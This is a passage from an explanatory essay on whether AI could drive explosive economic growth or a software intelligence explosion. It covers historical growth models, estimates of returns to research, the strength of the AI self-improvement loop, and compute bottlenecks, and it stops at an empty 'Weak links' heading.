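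One common explanation for the slowdown is that modern technology increased the demand for skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. A fuller version of Kremer's model can also produce it. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes gradually rise above subsistence. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth falls, which eventually undermines the acceleration that raised their incomes.

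As economies grew richer, extra output stopped leading to more people. It now mostly goes into higher living standards and more machines, but until recently only people could have ideas.

In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Each generation, investment adds to every input a number of units equal to current output. After one generation there are 2 units of each input and output is 4. After two there are 6 and output is 36, and after three there are 42 and output is 1,764. The inputs follow the same sequence as in Ord's example of discrete rounds.

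If technology stays at 1, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the number of workers is fixed as well, capital and skills run into diminishing returns and growth slows down. So growth in the same economy can keep accelerating, stay steady or slow down, depending on which inputs the economy can buy more of.

### AI workers as a new population

An economy can use its output to build AI systems, much as earlier economies could use theirs to feed more people. If those systems do research, more output can again lead to more researchers, then to more ideas and more output, without the twenty years it takes for people to grow up.

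In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. He first argues that models in which ideas drive long-run growth imply that AI could cause explosive growth.

His second argument is about capital. In standard growth models, building more machines eventually brings smaller and smaller gains because there aren't enough workers to use them. Coefficient Giving's summary of the report explains that the models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. That condition is demanding, and jobs that AI can't do could become bottlenecks, as discussed later.

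The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result depends on a knife-edge assumption. If AI replaces all labour, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of capital, including AI. If α is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If α is even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is greater, output heads for infinity. On this view, the modellers got explosive growth by choosing a convenient value of α.

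This is a good objection to an explosion that comes from capital alone, but it is weaker if AI also improves technology. Suppose α is 0.9 but AI researchers make technology rise with the 0.2 power of capital. Output is then proportional to K^1.1, and growth accelerates. The 0.2 is invented, and with a value below 0.1 growth would slow instead. So the argument depends on how much additional research effort improves technology, and the long history of population and output provides little evidence about that.

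Davidson's third argument doesn't depend on a model of growth. People don't fully understand why growth sped up over the long run or why it has been steady since 1900. Since growth has sped up a lot before, he thinks forecasters should assign some probability to it speeding up again. This seems right, but they can't work out from this argument how much probability to assign.

### Growth in steps

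A rising growth rate may not have come from a smooth feedback loop at all. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, described history as a series of periods in which growth was exponential, each much faster than the one before. His preferred fit has three:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
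| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson asked what would happen if the next jump were similar in size. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by the past jumps gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson more cautiously gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", with the new growth mode arriving within the next century.

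The dates are much less certain. If each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by about as much as an earlier one did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900, it got the doubling time of the industrial mode almost exactly right, at 6.4 years. But it put the start of that mode's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020, and it predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, when the actual figure was 37-fold.

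"Almost exactly right" here only means that two fits agree with each other, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the shift from farming to industry was still under way. He also tried a four-mode model whose last mode has a doubling time of 15 years, much closer to what economists observe. In that model, the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from less than three weeks to four years.

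The forecast is based on only two jumps between economic modes. Hanson gets a third by counting the change from the slow growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the spread of human hunters, which is a stretch. Even if new modes tend to grow much faster, two or three examples are too few to estimate how much faster the next one would grow.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Both Roodman's curve and Hanson's steps depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplies many of these estimates, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A historical database that Roodman used to weight his figures gives uncertainties of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

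Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that economists had mostly ignored, and found that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a trend of accelerating growth since the first farmers.

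A small error in the population estimates can reverse the pattern of accelerating growth. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years from then until 1500, so growth apparently sped up long before industry. But if the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, which is well within the stated uncertainty, the doubling time was about 1,670 years before AD 1 and 2,040 years after it, so growth slowed.

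Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but he didn't think this helped the one-off explanation much. Growth also accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single noisy hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel's argument relies partly on how different the economies were. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind and had almost no organised research, so it would be surprising if one equation with constant parameters described both them and modern industry.

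The dispute over whether growth rose smoothly or in steps matters less for AI than it first appears. If growth rose smoothly, that supports the feedback loop. If it rose in steps, the feedback loop loses most of its historical evidence, but growth still accelerated at each step. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* makes this point and observes that the period since the Industrial Revolution is far shorter than the earlier ones and has had by far the fastest growth, which leaves open whether a still faster mode of growth is possible. Garfinkel's critique does remove most of the reason to expect the change at any particular time, because the claim that history was on course for a change in the early twenty-first century depends on the smooth curve, which is based on numbers that are partly guesses.

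### Two centuries of steady growth

The best data favour steady growth. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. In economies at the technological frontier, it has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson sees no sign of acceleration and, if anything, a slowdown in recent data. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during this period, and none produced a lasting rise in the growth rate. This record is a strong precedent for expecting AI to be another technology of this kind.

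Roodman describes a conventional forecast that world output will grow by 2.5% a year or less later this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. The forecast relies on growth being steady, and he doesn't think economists have a good explanation for why it would be. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. When those rates depend on output, as everything else in the model does, steady growth almost never occurs. Population growth is one possible explanation, but it fell about fourfold in the United States between the 1820s and the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed.

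Without an explanation for the two-century pattern, it is hard to know what would end it. The pattern is still evidence, and arguably stronger evidence than its length in years suggests. Two centuries are under 2% of the time since 10,000 BC, but on Roodman's figures, between six and seven of the about 15 doublings of world output in that time came after 1820. A hyperbolic model predicts faster growth with each doubling, not with each century, so the failure of growth to keep accelerating in recent decades is a serious problem for it.

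If AI were about to break the pattern, some economic statistics should change before growth explodes. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for such changes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers and software were replacing labour on a large scale, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should receive a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of all capital. Productivity growth had not accelerated. The two shares had been rising, but at their recent pace they would have taken about a century to reach the levels his model requires for a singularity, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

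Nordhaus's method is better than extrapolating from the Stone Age because it tests the mechanism that is supposed to cause an explosion. But its straight-line projections could give warning far too late, because the shares he tracks could rise slowly for years and then quickly once AI became able to do most work. He also published before ChatGPT came out, when AI did very little in the economy. His results are therefore good evidence that computers hadn't started an explosion by then, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do research.

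### What a few precedents can support

The growth rate of the world economy rose with industry and probably with farming, and a forecaster who gives no probability to another rise is ignoring this history. Two cases are too few to predict the date or size of the next rise, or even to establish a clear frequency. Two changes in 2 million years make the chance of a third in this century look negligible. On Hanson's figures, however, output doubled about 26 times over that period, and at recent rates it would double about five more times in a century, which makes a third change look quite possible. The choice between counting in years and counting in doublings matters a great deal when the record is used as a prior, as a later section explains.

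Both changes unfolded over generations. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy. In Hanson's four-mode model, the transition to modern industrial growth starts to dominate in 1730 and gives way to the faster mode in 1903. No one has seen the world economy's growth rate jump within a few years. But those roughly 170 years were only about a fifth of the time a farming economy took to double, and a fifth of today's doubling time is about four years. Nobody knows whether transitions scale with doubling time, and a single case is poor evidence that they do.

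In the period with good data, growth has not kept accelerating. After industrialisation, growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at a new, fairly steady rate, which resembles the path Ord considers plausible for AI. The precedents therefore support a large change in the growth rate much better than they support endless acceleration.

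## Returns to research and the condition for runaway growth

In Kremer's model of economic history, larger populations produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. AI research could form a similar loop, in which better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. The loop can still die out, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to explain what determines whether the loop dies out.

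Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, every doubling is shorter than the last, and even an endless series of them takes only eight months in total.

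Ideas get harder to find in both the intelligence explosion and steady-progress models. Each doubling of AI efficiency also doubles the AI research workforce, so progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### Deriving the condition

A standard equation from growth economics expresses the same idea:

dA/dt = R^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises total output by only 52%, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.

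The condition for acceleration takes three steps:

1. Divide by A to get the growth rate of software: R^a × A^(−b).
2. Suppose AI does all the research, with no human researchers, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A.
3. Replace R with A. The growth rate becomes A^(a−b), apart from a constant.

The difference a − b is the exponent e from the earlier growth equation. Growth accelerates if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b is greater than 1. It slows down if r is less than 1 and stays exponential only if r is exactly 1.

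Forecasters can estimate r before AI does any research by itself. While people do the research, software grows at a constant rate only if a times the growth rate of research effort equals b times the growth rate of software. Software then grows r = a/b times as fast as research effort. If r is 1.4, software doubles 1.4 times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Any positive r produces steady growth as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips at a steady rate, so decades of smooth exponential progress are compatible with r above or below 1.

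### Two cases close to the threshold

If b is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then a is 0.6 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of A takes about 93% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of about 15 times as long as the first. If b is still 0.5 but r is 0.8, then a is 0.4 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

If the first doubling takes 30 days in both cases, the second takes 28 days with r at 1.2 and 32 days with r at 0.8. It would be very hard to tell these apart using real data. Here is how far software efficiency has risen in each case, with months of 30 days:

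| Months | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 59 | 21 |
| 10 | about 65,000 | about 220 |
| 14 | about a trillion | about 1,000 |

The trillion comes from the formula and isn't a forecast. Ord's argument about generation times implies that doublings can't keep getting shorter forever, and software presumably has some maximum efficiency on any given set of chips.

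The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. Forethought's examples leave out duplicated work, which means setting a to 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last instead of 93%, and the whole series takes about nine times as long as the first doubling instead of 15 times. If r is 3, successive doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

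Davidson, who has also written a report with Thomas Houlden on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, thinks capabilities could rise a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, which can happen without an explosion. If the first doubling takes 30 days and b is 0.5, ten doublings take about seven and a half months when r is 1.2 and about 14 months when r is 0.8. With r still at 0.8, a first doubling of 26 days would bring the total to about a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Over the first year, the initial speed of automated research can therefore matter as much as r.

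### Estimates of r from past research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast the software in some field has improved with how fast research effort in that field has grown. Forethought collected estimates for several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a widely used optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
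| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The most relevant of these estimates is for image recognition. The computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to measure effort. The estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of these estimates doesn't establish that r was above 1. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

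The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. Efficiency in the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4, which Forethought warns should be treated especially cautiously.

Forethought then raises its estimate of r for two reasons. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as faster ways of running a finished model, which might as much as double r. Counting new abilities might double it again, because most of these studies measured only the compute needed to match earlier levels of performance. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

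But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more experiments every year, and each new scale of computing gave them new problems with easy solutions. They would have neither advantage on fixed hardware, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

This range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it supports neither outcome over the other. The adjustments behind it are also mostly judgement. Someone who accepted the image recognition figure and the cut for fixed hardware, but not the two upward adjustments, would get an r of about 0.7 and expect growth to fizzle out. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes, and that confidence either way would be a mistake. The range supports the warning against confidence better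 than it supports the claim that an explosion is decently likely.

r also won't stay constant. It has to fall to zero when software reaches its physical limits, so the loop could start above the threshold and later drop below it. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limits are just above human level, partly because training the first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If AI reaches full automation soon, r will have had less time to fall. People who expect automation early therefore have some reason to expect an explosion as well.

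### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's estimate applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Today humans still do much of it, so doubling the efficiency of software doesn't double the research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this intermediate stage to find when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips.

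In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if its strength is above 1:

strength = r × k

k is the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. In the fully automated case derived above, k was 1, so r alone determined the outcome.

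Their calibration goes as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that go into research. That makes r about 1.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI. This comes from the relationship between ECI and training compute, and assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute.
3. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort of the last. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point, continuously compounded.

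To see whether AI is that useful yet, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies then hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% required. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56.

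Even this is probably an overestimate, because the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making people more productive also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, since research needs chips as well.

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on how much the next ECI point would raise productivity. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17% in the same continuously compounded terms, which is above the threshold. This example is hypothetical, but the economists do think the productivity gain per point has been rising. The calibration is therefore better evidence about the past year or so than about the next one.

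The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this rate, for all parts of AI development combined, that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the average of 9% exceeds.

The tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the calibration. By the same conversion into ECI points, it would add 15 points a year without any extra training compute, but Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points while training compute was also growing. Either tenfold is too high or the conversion is wrong. An r of about 1 looks more consistent, but if that value is wrong, the model's conclusion may be too.

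In a METR note with the same title, two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The model also allows for other feedback loops. AI companies can spend the revenue from better models on more chips and data, which improves the models again. Acceleration could therefore sustain itself even if the software loop were slightly too weak to sustain it alone. It would probably be slower, because building data centres takes time.

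Even if the software loop is strong enough for runaway growth, its effects could be narrower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. AI might become superb at tasks that a computer can check automatically, including much of algorithm design, without improving as quickly at work where success is hard to judge. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while the wider economy changed much less.

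### Objections from falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that research productivity is falling. In their most famous example, keeping up the steady doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that each researcher contributed less growth than researchers had in the past in fields as different as farming and medicine.

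This shows that b is above zero, but a software intelligence explosion only requires b to be smaller than a. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled around 20 times, which makes r about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for AI chips. So the standard example of falling research productivity comes from a field where r is far above the threshold. People did the research, and doubling chip density doesn't double the number of people, so chip progress didn't run away.

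Evidence from the whole economy is worse for the explosion hypothesis. Research effort has grown faster than output per person for decades, which puts r below 1. Neither chips nor the whole economy is an obvious guide to AI software, and estimates of r for individual kinds of algorithm are spread across the range between the two.

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising difficulty makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But growth can explode in the toy model above even though difficulty rises, so the important question is how fast difficulty rises compared with the workforce.

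Thorstad raises five objections to the singularity hypothesis's assumptions about growth, including the point about ideas. Another, that a single slow component can hold up a whole system, is strong and is the subject of the next section.

He also argues that growth will run into physical constraints, such as the size of atoms and the cost of chip factories. As with the ceilings that Ord lists, how much these constraints matter depends largely on how far away they are. These two matter less at the start of a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't need better chips.

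A fourth objection is the chess argument from earlier, that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. Cunningham and colleagues build this pattern into their model, where each doubling of efficiency adds the same 4.5 points to the ECI. Acceleration is still possible because each point might multiply research effort by the same factor. A sceptic would therefore have to show that additional points stop adding much to research, and the limited evidence so far suggests that they have been adding more.

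The remaining objection is Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders. That burden is harder to assign once AI does the research on fixed chips, because even steady exponential growth then requires r to be exactly 1. The estimates include both 0.8 and 1.2, so an r of 1.2 isn't an extraordinary claim compared with an r of 0.8. Showing that an acceleration would last takes much stronger evidence than showing that one would begin, because r would have to stay above 1 through the many doublings needed to leave human intelligence far behind.

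### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He thinks diminishing returns are too steep for runaway growth, even if AI does all the research. He still expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have often underestimated it.

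Naam illustrates the loop with the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own numbers imply a much smaller gap. A strength of 0.56 needs to be only 1.8 times as large to reach 1. The difference comes down to how much one thinks research effort has risen. With r at 1 and 16 points of ECI, the model gives:

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop | Further increase needed |
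|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 12-fold | about 1 | none |

Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a post listed in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic, whose contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. So a two- to fourfold productivity gain is a reasonable guess for a leading AI company, though estimates based on self-reports or lines of code could be well off.

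A gap of five to ten times follows if research labour makes up only part of research effort. The calculation below isn't the only route to that range, but its inputs are plausible:

1. Suppose AI has made researchers two to four times as productive.
2. Give labour a weight of one-third in research effort, based on an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. The rest is mostly computing.
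3. Total research effort has then risen by a factor of only 1.26 to 1.59 (the cube roots of 2 and 4).
4. Spread over 16 ECI points, this is 1.4% to 2.9% per point, compared with the 15% required.
5. The loop's strength is 0.09 to 0.19, so it would have to be 5.3 to 10.7 times as strong.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the weight given to labour. If labour counts for all of research effort, the same productivity gains leave a gap of only 1.8 to 3.6 times. A weight of one-third seems more accurate for today's companies, which spend heavily on experiments, so Naam's range fairly describes a loop in which AI mostly helps people work faster.

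The loop may not be this weak after full automation, because the calculation measures how much AI has helped human researchers so far, and replacing them could change the relationship completely. Suppose AI did all the research labour, the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to software efficiency, and labour kept its weight of one-third. If each experiment still needed as much compute as before, k would be one-third, and runaway growth would require an r above 3. That is near the top of Forethought's range of 1 to 4, before its reduction for fixed hardware. If better software also reduced the compute needed per experiment by the same proportion, k would be 1 again, and an r just above 1 would be enough. Neither threshold depends on how productive today's AI tools are.

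In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam makes another argument that does apply to full automation, based on experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. Adding agents speeds up work on many problems but helps much less with problems that are too hard for a few agents, and the gains often shrink very quickly. This means that a is small in the growth equation. Estimates of r from human research could then be too high for AI, since a million copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than a million different people would.

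METR found something similar when it had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The curve for agents comes from a single run on one task, so it can't settle the value of a, but unlike the historical estimates of r, it is direct evidence about AI researchers.

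Such experiments are also limited as evidence because they only add more copies of the same model, while in a software intelligence explosion the models would also get better. A better model might find improvements that no number of copies of the old one would, and the returns to better models could be much higher than to more copies.

Naam also points to the lack of any visible acceleration in AI progress. *Iron Makes Iron* reports a more recent METR estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate (examined in a later section). Even a doubling wouldn't show that the loop's strength had passed 1, because a weaker loop also speeds up progress while AI is becoming more useful, as does spending more on chips.

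## Limits from computing power, experiments and slow tasks

Even if r is high, a million AI researchers might not add much research effort, because thinking is only part of the work. Researchers also have to run experiments, which occupy chips for hours or months, and AI may be unable to do some research tasks.

### The slowest part of a project

Suppose a research project is a chain of tasks, and AI makes all of them m times as fast except for a share s, which stays at human speed. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

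1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, making the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole project 5.3 times, and making the rest a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times. The limit is ten times, because a 100-day project would still take ten days if AI did the other 90 days' work instantly. Near that limit, making AI faster adds almost nothing, but AI that could take over half of the remaining human work would double the limit to 20 times.

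The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that uses computing power for two processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If each uses half the computing power, unlimited progress on one only halves the total. They expect "growth spurts" in such cases, ending once the other process accounts for most of the computation. Some software also has little room left to improve. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

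*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, allows tasks to partly substitute for one another. People move to the work that AI can't do, and plentiful AI output elsewhere partly makes up for the shortage of human work. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, nothing can replace the human work, and a human-only share of a tenth limits research to ten times what the same people could do without AI. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times.

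The limit also rises as AI learns more tasks. To estimate how fast, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that long tasks are as common in research as among METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

In his model, growth runs away only if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough and AI labour gets cheap enough to run. He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, much like r. His central estimates are 3.45 for the shrinking of human work and 1.07 for the cost of AI labour, though both ranges extend well below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, which he warns is not the probability of an explosion. The cost of AI labour is the only obstacle in 37% of them, and human work in 7%.

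On these numbers, tasks that only people can do are a fairly minor problem. This assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. A good researcher might take ten minutes to decide which surprising result to trust, but AI could still be bad at this long after it can do week-long programming jobs. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

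### How far labour can replace chips

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Both are set to 1 today, and the halves in the formula give them equal weight. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher.

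If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit. With the chips fixed at K = 1, research effort then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). For σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 2. For σ = 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the ceiling is 16. At σ = 1, the function becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
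|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, the function is the same as the task-chain formula with half the work still done at its old speed. At higher values, a company's research could speed up considerably before the company learned whether a ceiling exists. For example, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort 5.3 times if σ is 0.8 and ten times if it is 1.

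The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, in line with its share of spending, it falls from 16 to about 5 at σ = 0.8.

Even a high ceiling on research effort would eventually stop an explosion, because progress slows when effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is below 1 and chips are fixed, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

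Even σ = 1 does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because if labour's weight is one-third, r must exceed the earlier threshold of 3. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, divide their estimates of r by three. Most of the estimates were above 1, but the division brings all of them below 1.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

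Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by raising computing per researcher by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, σ should be above 1.

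With computing power as the input, Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which means no ceiling. But frontier models grew enormously, so an experiment close to frontier scale took far more computing power each year. They therefore also estimate σ with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input, and get −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

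Both versions start from the fact that spending shifted from wages towards computing. A unit of computing was getting cheaper, and when buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, it is probably replacing something else. But a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Measured in experiments, the same shift in spending probably means that buyers can't do without them.

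Neither estimate is solid, because the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Research compute then cancels out of the second calculation, so the −0.10 reflects how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

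The ratio is in doubt because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the same wrong ratio for every year would not distort the results, but they would be distorted if the true ratio changed over time.

The figure of 2.58 also depends heavily on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the figure fell to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but with equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times, while 2.58 implies no ceiling.

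In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this estimate as the only one for AI research and called it inconclusive. In October 2026, Tadepalli took his figure of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, not from a new measurement, and let it range from 0 to 0.83.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Evidently it found AI labour a good use of chips, some of which could have run experiments instead. This is indirect evidence about how well AI labour can substitute for compute, but it shows only that more AI labour was useful at the current mix of the two, which is true at any elasticity of substitution above zero.

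Ho and Whitfill suggest that a better test would be to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper test, asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Weak links

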